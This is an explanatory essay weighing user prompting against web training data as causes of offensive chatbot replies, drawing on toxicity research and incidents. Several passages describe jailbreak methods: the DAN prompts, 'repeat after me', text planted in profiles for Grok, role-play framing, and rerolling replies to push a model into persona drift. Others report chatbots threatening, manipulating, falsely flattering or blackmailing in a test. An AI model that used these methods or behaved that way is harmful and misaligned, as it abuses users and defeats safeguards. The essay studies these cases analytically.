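# How user prompting and web-scraped training data shape offensive chatbot outputs

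## How a chatbot's reply is produced and how offensiveness is measured

A chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots occasionally produce racist, abusive or very strange replies, and people disagree about who is at fault. If a chatbot posts a slur on a social network, some people blame the user, who may have goaded it into the reply. Others blame the training data, because much of it came from public web pages, where slurs are easy to find. Still others blame the company, which wrote the chatbot's instructions and chose its safeguards. All three explanations can be true of the same reply.

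### From web page to reply

Chatbots are trained on web-scraped data, which is text that programs collect automatically and in bulk from public web pages. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model it released in 2019, on 40 gigabytes of this text, and trained GPT-3 on a mix of scraped pages, books and Wikipedia. Before training, developers often run a toxicity classifier, a program that scores text for rudeness, hate, threats or sexual content, over the whole collection and remove whatever it flags. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 241 papers on one such classifier, notes that Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this.

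Pretraining, the largest stage of training, comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token slightly more probable. Repeating this many times produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever manner it began. Such a model would plausibly continue a racist forum post with more of the same, just as it would continue a recipe.

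A base model makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. For instance, they fine-tune it on examples of good answers and reward replies that human raters or other models prefer. Later training, which many papers call post-training, covers all such changes to the base model's weights. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) say in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* that it has substantially reduced toxic output but not eliminated it.

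A model's weights normally stay fixed during a chat, but its context changes. The context is all the text the model receives before it replies. It usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Retrieved material may follow, such as search results or, on a social network, other people's recent posts. Then come the conversation so far and the user's latest prompt. The model processes all this as one sequence, which can include a slur that neither the user nor the developer typed.

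The reply comes out one token at a time. The model computes a probability for each candidate, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence, and the model computes again. This is sampling. Developers often trim the candidates before the draw. Gehman and colleagues, for example, used a rule that keeps only the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to 0.9. For a reply made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probabilities multiply:

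P(reply | context, weights) = P(w₁ | context, weights) × P(w₂ | context, w₁, weights) × … × P(wₙ | context, w₁ … wₙ₋₁, weights)

The vertical bar means "given". Users and developers both write the context, while training sets the weights. A scraped web page can influence the reply only through its effect on the weights during training, unless a search fetches the page again and adds it to the context. Developers therefore influence both the context and the weights. They also choose the sampling rule and any filter that checks the finished reply, neither of which appears in the formula.

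Changing the sampling rule alone does not reliably prevent toxic output. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero and gave GPT-2 toxic openings to continue. In 25 tries per opening, the model produced at least one toxic continuation for 81% of the openings, compared with 88% without the ban.

The random draw also makes a screenshot of one bad reply weak evidence of how often such replies occur. The person who posted it may have tried once or two hundred times. If a context has a 1% chance of producing a slur on each try, 100 tries have a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

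### What "caused by" means for a reply

Both the context and the weights contribute to every chatbot reply, so neither the prompt nor the training data produces one alone. We can still ask how likely the reply would have been if the context or the weights had been different. A long tradition in philosophy analyses causation through counterfactual questions like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the philosopher David Lewis's version for chance events, in which an effect depends causally on an earlier event if, without that event, the chance of the effect would have been much less than it actually was. "Much less" is the right standard for chatbots because sampling leaves some chance of an offensive reply in a great many contexts.

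Goethals and colleagues tested the effects of the model and the prompt separately by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They used two small open base models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, and ran each prompt 100 times. Given an unfinished sentence containing the words "band of merry Trump-", Llama produced toxic text in 27 runs and OLMo in 3. Both models received the same prompt, so the difference comes from their weights. Llama also produced toxic text in 9 runs of a prompt about the website Breitbart's call to fly the Confederate flag. When the researchers masked the name "Bannon" in that prompt, the count fell to 0, and the change in the prompt accounts for the drop because the weights stayed the same.

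These counts are small. Nine toxic runs in 100 are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, and zero in 100 is consistent with a rate as high as 4%. Masking the word "Under" in the Breitbart prompt also brought the count to 0, so a word can pass the counterfactual test without being offensive and without its author being to blame for the reply.

Swapping one model for another also changes several things at once. Llama and OLMo differ in size, training data and training procedure, so the gap between them shows that weights matter but not which part of training caused it. To attribute a slur to scraped text, researchers need to train the same model with and without that text, while attributing it to later training requires comparing one model before and after that stage. A suspect line in a system prompt is much easier to test, because the developer can delete it and run the same conversation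 again.

The test can identify more than one cause, since a user's goading and the offensive text in the training data may both have been necessary. It can also identify none if the user demands slurs and the system prompt independently orders them, because deleting either instruction may leave the chance of a slur as high as before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that cases with two sufficient causes make poor tests of any theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

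### How researchers score offensiveness

All such comparisons require counting offensive replies, and nobody can read millions of them, so researchers mostly rely on toxicity classifiers. The best known is Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably make other people leave the conversation, and lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexual content. Jigsaw built the tool for comment sections, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to grade their models' output and remove harmful training data, Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Jigsaw's *Sunset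 Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day.

Detoxify is a free alternative that anyone can run on their own computer. Hanu and Thewlis report in *Detoxify* that they trained it on comments from Jigsaw's public competitions, and its scores measure much the same things as Perspective's. OpenAI's moderation tool returns flags as well as scores. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, it gives an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as hate, harassment and violence. On a summary measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.95 for sexual content, 0.79 for hate and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

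To count toxic outputs, someone has to pick a threshold score and treat everything above it as toxic. Gehman and colleagues used 0.5 for Perspective, while an exchange on Detoxify's GitHub page suggests 0.7 as a starting point. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so two teams using different thresholds can test the same chatbot with the same classifier and publish different rates. The classifier may also change. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which rescoring the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version reduced the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. Rates from different years are therefore hard to compare, even with the same threshold.

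Researchers disagree about what a score of 0.8 means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real body of text. Suppose the scores were perfectly accurate on that set, so that 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1 that a text was toxic. If only one chatbot reply in 100 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying them by 4 gives odds of 4 to 99, so a reply that scores 0.8 has about a 4% chance of being toxic.

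The errors also follow a pattern. Classifiers lean heavily on vocabulary, and this produces false alarms on several kinds of inoffensive text:

- **Dialect.** Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, according to research that Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review. Part of the fault lies with the people who labelled the training examples, since they marked fewer such tweets as offensive once researchers told them the likely dialect.
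- **Mentions of minority groups.** In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. OpenAI concedes that its tool may be biased in a similar way, and says it reduced the problem by adding synthetic training sentences that pair the same insult with a group of people and with a harmless object.
- **Text that quotes or rebuts hate.** Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested replies that repeat a hateful claim in order to refute it, such as one tracing a claim about Jewish greed to medieval stereotypes. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of them. GPT-4, which the team simply asked to classify the texts, wrongly flagged about 9%.

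The last error matters most for chatbots, because a well-behaved chatbot often has to name what it declines to endorse. OpenAI warns developers that its tool can flag a refusal that discusses harmful content.

Relying on vocabulary also makes classifiers miss hateful text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. Perspective missed 21% of the hateful texts in a set of long reader comments with openly hateful examples, and 75% in a partly machine-written set where the hate is implied and slurs are rare. A chatbot that has learned to avoid slurs but still demeans people could therefore be rated less offensive than it is.

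Some problems come from using a comment classifier to score chatbot replies. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgement, they agreed with it on 88 of 100 human-written texts and 80 of 100 texts by GPT-2. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) argues that Perspective is unlikely to give meaningful scores for generated text that differs much from its training comments in length, topic or style. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult later in a long answer does not affect the score. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, so a chatbot's reply of "Yes, exactly" to a racist remark does not look toxic.

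### Offensive replies and bizarre ones

Many of the best-known chatbot incidents did not involve hate. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, told a *New York Times* columnist that it wanted to be free and alive, and tried to convince him that he was not happily married. The computer scientist Michael Littman said in Brown University's *Are AI chatbots off the rails* (2023) that most offensive chatbot replies no longer surprised him, but this one did because it resembled emotional manipulation.

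An offensive reply insults, demeans or threatens people, or is obscene. A merely bizarre reply is eerie, incoherent or wildly out of place without doing any of that. Some replies are both offensive and bizarre, but the tools are much better at detecting offensiveness. None of OpenAI's thirteen categories covers strangeness or emotional manipulation, and a declaration of love contains few words that a toxicity classifier would score as toxic. Classifier counts are therefore evidence about offensive replies, and researchers have to read the transcripts to study bizarre ones.

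## The view that users lead chatbots into offensive replies

Michael Littman, the computer scientist whom the Bing conversation surprised, thought that most other notorious chatbot replies occurred because someone had worked to get them. He told Brown University in February 2023 that a "mini-industry" had grown up around making chatbots say offensive things, and that the people in it were good at the job. He said the user usually leads the chatbot "right up to the precipice" and then gives it "a gentle push". Littman accepted that the replies were offensive but doubted that they revealed much about the program, whose task is to produce text that fits its context. He said that it "says different things" when given different contexts.

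Littman compares chatbots to improvising actors, who accept whatever the other actors offer and add to it. If a partner announces that the ship is sinking, the improviser starts bailing, because pointing out that there is no ship would end the scene. Littman argues that language models learn a similar habit by training on billions of words of human text to supply whatever plausibly comes next. A user who wants a particular line can therefore set up a scene in which that line comes next. An actor need not believe a line to say it, and according to Littman, the program has no opinions or feelings to reveal.

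In his main example, a user tells the chatbot that it is a playwright, that its play is about racism and that one character is extremely racist, then asks what that character might say. The chatbot writes racist dialogue, and people present it as an offensive statement by the chatbot, leaving out the request. The dialogue is a competent answer to a question that real playwrights face, and few people would call a human writer racist for producing the same lines. But without the request, the lines look like the chatbot's own opinion, and a toxicity classifier that receives only the reply misjudges them in the same way.

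Developers cannot simply block requests for a bigot's dialogue, because novelists, teachers and people who train content moderators have legitimate reasons to make them. Their requests can match, word for word, those of users trying to provoke an offensive reply.

Littman's mini-industry did exist. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an Understanding AI article on chatbot personas, describes its most famous product, a prompt from December 2022 that told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN. DAN, short for "do anything now", was a character free of the rules that bind ordinary chatbots. When OpenAI blocked one version of the prompt, users wrote another, and there were at least 13 versions over the following year. The DAN prompt unlocked illicit content in general, so it is only indirect evidence about slurs and insults. Still, users would not have needed to keep writing new versions if they could have gotten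 forbidden text by asking for it directly.

### Sejnowski's mirror

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, describes people who lead a chatbot without meaning to, whereas Littman's users mostly know what they are doing. In a February 2023 paper in *Neural Computation*, he proposed that a language model can adopt many personas and that the questioner's manner determines which one it adopts. "The persona of the interviewer is mirrored back," he says in the Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023). When he talks to ChatGPT, another neuroscientist seems to be talking back. People who bring up emotional or philosophical ideas get emotional or philosophical answers, which they may find frightening. The chatbot also adopts the questioner's opinions, so its answers can strengthen the questioner's biases.

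Sejnowski calls this a reverse Turing test. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person questions a hidden partner to work out whether it is a machine. In the reversed version, the machine's answers show how intelligent the questioner is.

The evidence for the idea is thinner than the publicity suggests. The Salk Institute's announcement says that Sejnowski tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA. But Sejnowski, in *Brains and AI*, a set of lecture slides, credits the LaMDA conversations to Blake Lemoine and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who both worked at Google, and the best-known GPT-3 exchange to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and a colleague. His argument starts from how differently these interviews turned out:

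- Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA replied "Absolutely" and added that it was a person.
- Agüera y Arcas described three children in a playground, one of whom gives a dandelion to another, who squashes it. He asked what the children might be thinking, and LaMDA gave sensible answers about hurt feelings and bullying.
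- Hofstadter and his colleague asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel. It answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. It also informed them that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and Hofstadter called its answers "cluelessly clueless".

Each interviewer got answers in the spirit of his questions, as the mirror hypothesis predicts. However, the interviewers asked about different subjects, and Hofstadter used a different model, so the comparison cannot isolate the influence of the person asking. Hofstadter's case also fits poorly with the claim that models reflect their questioner's intelligence. He has won a Pulitzer Prize, but he got nonsense because he deliberately typed nonsense, and the model had only his words to respond to.

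Sejnowski ran a small experiment on GPT-3 with better controls. He gave the model Hofstadter's questions after a line describing it as a highly intelligent question-answering bot. GPT-3 correctly placed the 1992 Olympics in Barcelona, and gave 10 hours and 33 minutes for the walk across the English Channel. (The Salk Institute attributes the 18-hour answer to Sejnowski, but his slides attribute it to Hofstadter.) Sejnowski then added a sentence telling the bot to reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions, and asked everything again. GPT-3 still answered Barcelona, but it now replied "Nonsense" to the question about the walk and to one about moving the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt.

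The model and the questions stayed the same, so the added sentence probably accounts for the change, though the slides show only one answer to each question and sampling could have contributed. But the sentence is an explicit instruction, and a model that follows an instruction is not necessarily mirroring anyone. None of the questions invited an offensive reply. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the setup can determine whether a model answers as if a false premise were true. It does not show whether a chatbot becomes rude or gloomy when the questioner is.

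Sejnowski still draws a practical lesson, comparing chatbots to bicycles, which are wonderful "if you know how to ride one, otherwise you crash". The comparison makes users responsible for learning how to use a chatbot. But someone who gets into a disturbing conversation by accident is much less responsible for it than someone who spent an evening trying to produce one. And if developers know that many beginners have such conversations, they have a reason to examine the chatbot's design.

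### How a conversation narrows the possible replies

Both men rely on a mechanism that follows from how language models produce text. A model can predict the next words of a document more easily if it can tell what sort of person is writing it, so pretraining rewards good guesses about the author. The Understanding AI article demonstrates this with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Given 143 words from a recent piece by the writer's colleague, the model named the colleague, even though the model predated the piece. Later training teaches the model to write as one character, a friendly assistant, but the model still infers from the context who is speaking.

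A simplified formula helps to show what this does to a conversation. Suppose the model's predictions behave like a weighted average over a number of characters:

P(next token | context) = Σₖ P(character k | context) × P(next token | character k, context)

The Σ adds up the products over every character k. The formula describes only how the model's predictions behave, and nobody writes a list of characters into the model. At the start of a chat, nearly all the weight is on the assistant.

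By Bayes' rule, each new message multiplies the odds of one character against another by how many times better the message fits the first than the second. For example, a chat might begin with odds of 1 to 999 that the chatbot is playing a hostile character instead of the assistant. A user's message that fits a conversation with the hostile character four times better changes the odds to 4 to 999, which nobody would notice. Five such messages change them to 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even. None of the five needs to contain a slur or look alarming by itself.

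The chatbot's own replies can speed this up, because they join the context too. If the random draw produces a slightly hostile reply, that reply shifts the odds sharply, because the assistant would seldom have written it. Understanding AI calls the result persona drift. Each out-of-character reply makes another more likely.

Users can also exploit the randomness in a chatbot's replies, since many chatbots let people discard a reply and request another. Suppose that reaching an abusive reply takes three steps, and that the chatbot takes each step with a probability of 10%. A user who accepts the first reply each time will succeed in about one conversation in 1,000. A user who requests new replies until the chatbot takes each step will need about 10 replies per step, or 30 in all. The final transcript will show the chatbot moving steadily toward abuse, because it omits the 27 or so replies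 in which the chatbot didn't take the next step.

How far a message shifts the odds depends on the model. Developers have compiled huge sets of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and trained their models to resist them. According to Understanding AI, developers have mostly stopped casual users who try persona tricks, but experts still get past the safeguards regularly. In the example above, this training might reduce the effect of each message from a factor of four to two. Five messages would then raise the odds to only 32 to 999, a probability of about 3%.

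### Repeating what the user wrote

The user contributes most to an offensive reply when the chatbot simply repeats what the user gives it. A chatbot that repeats a slur on request would have repeated a harmless word in the same way, and it doesn't need training on racist writing to do so. The developer contributes by building a chatbot that will repeat anything and, on a social network, by giving it an account with an audience.

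The classic case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on March 23, 2016, for young Americans. Microsoft built it from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Users discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they wrote after the words "repeat after me". It was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but he also said Microsoft took full responsibility for failing to foresee that possibility.

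Lee's two statements are compatible. The first is about what made Tay post the messages, and the second is about who should have prevented it. A company that gives a public account to a program that will repeat anything can expect strangers to test what they can make it say.

James Vincent of The Verge reported at the time that Tay posted some of its offensive messages without a user asking it to repeat them. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The user had not mentioned Hitler. Other users may have been responsible, if Tay had picked up their phrases in earlier conversations, or the reply may have come from the public data. Microsoft published too little about how Tay worked for anyone to tell which explanation is right. Tay also predates large language models,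 so it is better evidence of how people treat chatbots than of how current ones produce their replies.

Ten years later, users played much the same trick on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on X (formerly Twitter). In August 2026, Grok posted a baseless claim that Musk watches child sexual abuse material, along with a call for his assassination. Users had put the text in their own profiles and found that Grok would repeat it if they asked, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026). Grok could do so only because its context included the profiles. The request therefore didn't need to contain any offensive words, and a reader who saw only the request and the reply would not have known where the accusation came from.

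InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays a Futurism article, reports that when users asked Grok to explain the posts, it attributed them to a prompt injection and said that nothing supported the accusation. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. The profiles partly fit that description. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) took the phrase "prompt-injection glitch" from the chatbot, but the phrase is less apt because the users had asked Grok to repeat something and it did.

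Grok's explanation of its earlier post is weak evidence. A model explains its past behaviour by predicting plausible text, as it does in any other reply. Grok had no record of the computation that produced the post, and when it wrote the explanation, its context could have included other people's theories about what had gone wrong.

### Role-play and false premises

When a user requests role-play, as in Littman's example, the user by contrast supplies only a character and an occasion, and the model writes every racist line. The offence still depends on the user's wording, because changing "racist" to "cheerful" in the request would remove it. But the user could not have predicted the dialogue in detail.

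Users sometimes give a chatbot a role without asking it to play one. In February 2024 a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they disliked its new name, SupremacyAGI, and asked to keep calling it Copilot. The user also objected to a law requiring people to answer the chatbot's questions and worship it, and said they would be more comfortable as equals and friends. Both the name and the law were fictitious. Copilot typically rejected the request, insisted on the name and added, "I am your superior and your master." If users pushed back, it threatened them. It warned one user of pain, torture and death, then ordered that person to kneel and beg for mercy. The prompt went viral, Understanding AI reports, and within days Microsoft called it an exploit and patched the problem.

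Like Hofstadter's question about walking across the Channel, the prompt takes something false for granted, and the easiest way to continue is to accept it. Littman's comparison with improvisers explains why Copilot went along, since correcting the premise would have ended the scene. It explains less of what Copilot did next. The user had proposed friendship between equals, which an obliging improviser could have accepted, but Copilot rejected the offer and added kneeling and torture, which the user had not mentioned. A likely source of these additions is fiction about machines that enslave people, which a name like SupremacyAGI calls to mind.

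Microsoft called the episode an "exploit", which implies that it was something users did to Copilot. But after Microsoft patched Copilot, the same prompt that had drawn threats in February 2024 produced a reply in which the chatbot insisted on being called Copilot. By the counterfactual test, the threats therefore required both the prompt that users found and Copilot as it was that month. Only Microsoft could change how Copilot responded to that prompt.

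### Gradual steering

A user can also steer a chatbot over many turns, even if no single message requests the final reply, quotes it or takes it for granted. Littman's image of the precipice describes people who do this deliberately, but others do it by accident. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian corporate recruiter, asked ChatGPT about the number pi and remarked that scientists seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. The chatbot called this incredibly insightful. Over several weeks Brooks developed a mathematical framework, and the chatbot falsely told him it could break all known encryption and make him a millionaire. He stayed up late and wrote to computer scientists to warn them of the danger.

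Once the chatbot had agreed with Brooks, its agreement became part of the context and made further agreement more likely. The replies were bizarre and flattering, but the same mechanism could just as well produce abuse. Understanding AI, which recounts the case, says it is hard to be sure that drift explains it, though a few simulated conversations have followed the same course.

Brooks influenced the outcome, since a different person would have had a different conversation. But he had not asked for flattery, and developers should expect a curious person to type something like his remark about dimensions. He was the one who ended up misled, so it would be strange to say that he led the chatbot astray. His case fits Sejnowski's account of users better than Littman's.

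On a social network, many users can together steer a chatbot into offensive replies, though no single user has much control over the result. Understanding AI describes it as plausible that Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 grew worse partly because the bot could see the attention they were attracting.

Steering is also the hardest case to judge from outside, because a reader needs the whole conversation to recognise it, including any replies the user discarded. One earlier message is usually enough to show that a user asked the chatbot to repeat something or play a part.

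### Limits of the view

Littman made an exception for part of the Bing conversation, which felt to him "less like an example of coaxing it to cross the line". Later in the same interview he partly withdrew this, saying that the chatbot's language was not so surprising because the *New York Times* columnist had kept asking about secret feelings. He called the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. Both remarks can be right. The questions about secrets explain why the chatbot began to confess things, but not why it contradicted the columnist about his own marriage and told him he was unhappy in it. A chatbot that was only improvising with him or mirroring him would have accepted his account.

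The view also rests on conversations that people chose to share. These show that goading works, but they can't be used to estimate what proportion of offensive replies follow goading. To estimate that, researchers have to count offensive replies to ordinary prompts and test statistically whether chatbots match the tone of their users.

Even when a user or tester did set the scene, it is unclear how much that excuses an offensive reply. Sharan Maiya, a researcher who trains chatbots to hold a character, makes a version of Littman's argument about safety experiments in which a model blackmails a fictional executive. Maiya told Understanding AI that if researchers write a story that builds towards an AI doing something bad, it is not very surprising when the AI does it. The article counters that companies also unintentionally place their models in settings that encourage toxic behaviour, and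 that a harmful action does harm whether or not the model is playing a part. That seems right for threats and insults that reach someone who never asked for them, but less so for the playwright's request, where the only reader wanted the lines.

The largest gap in this view is that it does not explain where the offensive material comes from. A chatbot can mirror a user only with words and ideas it can produce. A model that had never encountered racist speech could still repeat a slur on command, but it would write Littman's racist character poorly. Littman partly concedes this when he says that the program can draw on "the entire internet of feelings and opinions". Models also respond differently to the same user, as Llama and OLMo did when Goethals and colleagues gave them the same unfinished sentence.

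## The view that offensive replies come from web text in the training data

According to the training-data view, chatbots learn offensive language from the web pages they train on, and a prompt can only bring out what they learned. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model trained on abusive and prejudiced text will pick up both. They quote Birhane and Prabhu, who wrote that training AI on human cruelty along with everything else and "expecting it to reflect only the beauty is a fantasy."

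The argument rests on pretraining, which adjusts a model's weights to reduce a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose the next token in a racist forum post is a slur. The penalty is 9.2 (using natural logarithms) if the model gave the slur a probability of 1 in 10,000, but only 2.3 if it gave a probability of 1 in 10. Pretraining therefore rewards good predictions of hateful text as much as good predictions of any other text. The model learns both the offensive words and the kinds of text in which they appear, so a prompt that resembles such text makes those words more likely.

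If offensive replies come from web text in the training data, base models should sometimes produce offensive text even when no user has steered them toward it. Training them further on milder or more offensive text should also change how often they do.

### The RealToxicityPrompts experiments

Gehman and colleagues tested both predictions in 2020, and their study became the classic evidence for this view. They tested only base models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL), so their figures are a poor guide to how often today's chatbots offend. But the figures are useful evidence about pretraining, because no later training had added to its effects or hidden them.

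Base models produce offensive text even when no user provokes them. The team first had each model write 10,000 short passages from only a start-of-text marker, then estimated the highest toxicity score to expect in a batch of a given size. For every model, the expected highest score passed 0.5, the team's threshold for toxic text, within 100 passages. For most models, it passed 0.9 within 1,000.

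GPT-1 reached high toxicity scores fastest, although it was trained on about 7,000 books instead of web pages. A sample of sentences from those books also showed high levels of toxicity. The view therefore applies to training text in general, and the web matters because it supplies so much of that text.

For the main experiment, the team used an open imitation of GPT-2's training corpus, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, 100,000 in all, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, usually about 12 tokens long, became the prompt. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time.

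GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones. The other models had similar rates, 82% to 90% for toxic prompts and 44% to 60% for non-toxic ones.

It would be easy to misread the 50% as the chance that a non-toxic prompt gets a toxic continuation. It is the chance of getting at least one in 25 tries. If every prompt had the same chance p on each try, then

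1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.50, so p = 1 − 0.50^(1/25) ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7% per try. In reality some prompts are riskier than others, which makes the true average higher. In the extreme case, half the prompts would always lead to toxic text and the other half never would. GPT-3 would still get 50% on this measure, but its average per try would be 50% as well. The published figure therefore only places the average somewhere between 2.7% and 50%.

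The classifier probably flagged some inoffensive continuations as toxic. With 25 continuations per prompt, if it wrongly flagged 1% of inoffensive ones, 22% of prompts would get at least one false alarm.

The non-toxic prompts were also far from a sample of ordinary writing. Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the prompts were, because the offensive part often came in the second half of the sentence. At least 27,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts must therefore be the openings of toxic sentences. Some of these openings make an insult a likely continuation. The team found that, among the prompts that drew highly toxic text from every model, the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or to break off in the middle of a phrase like "full of". A prompt with a low toxicity score can still contain or invite offensive material.

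### A model that did not train only on Wikipedia

One of the five results, for a model Gehman and colleagues call CTRL-Wiki, seems to contradict the training-data view. At one point they describe the model as trained on just Wikipedia, yet it produced at least one toxic continuation for 44% of the non-toxic prompts, nearly as many as GPT-2. If a model could learn that much toxicity from Wikipedia alone, offensive web pages would hardly matter.

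But the paper's account of its methods shows that this description is wrong. CTRL was trained on Wikipedia, web pages and books, with a code at the start of each text to mark its source. CTRL-Wiki is the same model, with the same weights, but with the Wikipedia code placed in front of the prompt.

With nothing else in the context, the Wikipedia code made CTRL's output much less toxic, but adding half a sentence of web text removed most of that advantage. The comparison is evidence of how strongly context can affect the output of a single set of weights. It supports Littman's side of the argument more than it weakens the training-data view, because it can't show what a model trained only on Wikipedia would write.

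### Training GPT-2 on milder and nastier text

The best evidence for the training-data view comes from an experiment by Gehman and colleagues, who continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2% of the open corpus. They trained a second copy on about as many of the most toxic documents. Both copies then continued the same prompts, taken from other documents. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

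| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| After further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| After further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

The two copies had the same prompts and training procedure, so the difference between them must come from their training text. But the copy trained on toxic text was less toxic with a non-toxic prompt than with no prompt, probably because an ordinary opening made ordinary text more likely.

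Training on mild text halved the figure for non-toxic prompts, but the figure for toxic prompts was still 59%. The team suggests that GPT-2 may have memorised toxic passages, or that such passages affect a model more strongly and are harder to unlearn. The 150,000 mild documents may also have been too few to outweigh the roughly eight million in GPT-2's original corpus. The mildest documents presumably differed from the nastiest in subject as well as tone, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rude language.

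The team also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic without retraining it. The most successful method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal calculations as it writes. With PPLM, 17% of non-toxic prompts led to toxic text, compared with 23% after further training. These figures aren't directly comparable, because PPLM was so slow that the team ran it only ten times per prompt. If all prompts carried the same risk, the rate per try would be about 1.8% with PPLM and 1.0% for the retrained model.

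Newer base models also produce toxic text after non-toxic openings. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) took 10,376 passages from web pages and gave their openings to six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. Each model wrote one continuation per opening, always choosing the most probable next token. When the opening was not toxic, the resulting text was toxic 12% of the time, which is a rate per attempt. However, the team had cut each passage where a toxic continuation seemed most likely, and it counted misinformation and help with illegal activities as toxic, so the rate for insults and hate in response to ordinary openings is presumably lower.

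### How much hateful text training data contains

If models learn offensive language from their training text, the text must contain a fair amount of it. Gehman and colleagues checked OpenAI's training corpus for GPT-2. OpenAI had excluded links from Reddit forums on a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive communities, but the Perspective toxicity classifier still labeled 4.3% of the documents as toxic, twice the rate in an open imitation of the corpus.

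OpenAI's corpus did not record where its documents came from, so the team could trace only those that also appeared in the open corpus. Reddit users had shared at least 63,000 of the traceable documents on forums that Reddit has banned or quarantined. About 40,000 came from The_Donald, which is quarantined, and 4,000 from WhiteRights, which is banned. The true total must be higher because most of OpenAI's corpus was untraceable. But GPT-2 trained on the pages that these forums linked to, not on what their members wrote. Many links in the open corpus led to news sites, and members of a racist forum sometimes share ordinary news reports.

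Later models trained on much more of the web, mostly through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been archiving web pages since 2011. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) sampled 1% of the files in one of its releases, which gave them 5.8 million pages. Three hate-speech detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of these pages. One detector mostly caught racial slurs, another also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of the pages flagged by the third were pornography with violence toward particular ethnic groups.

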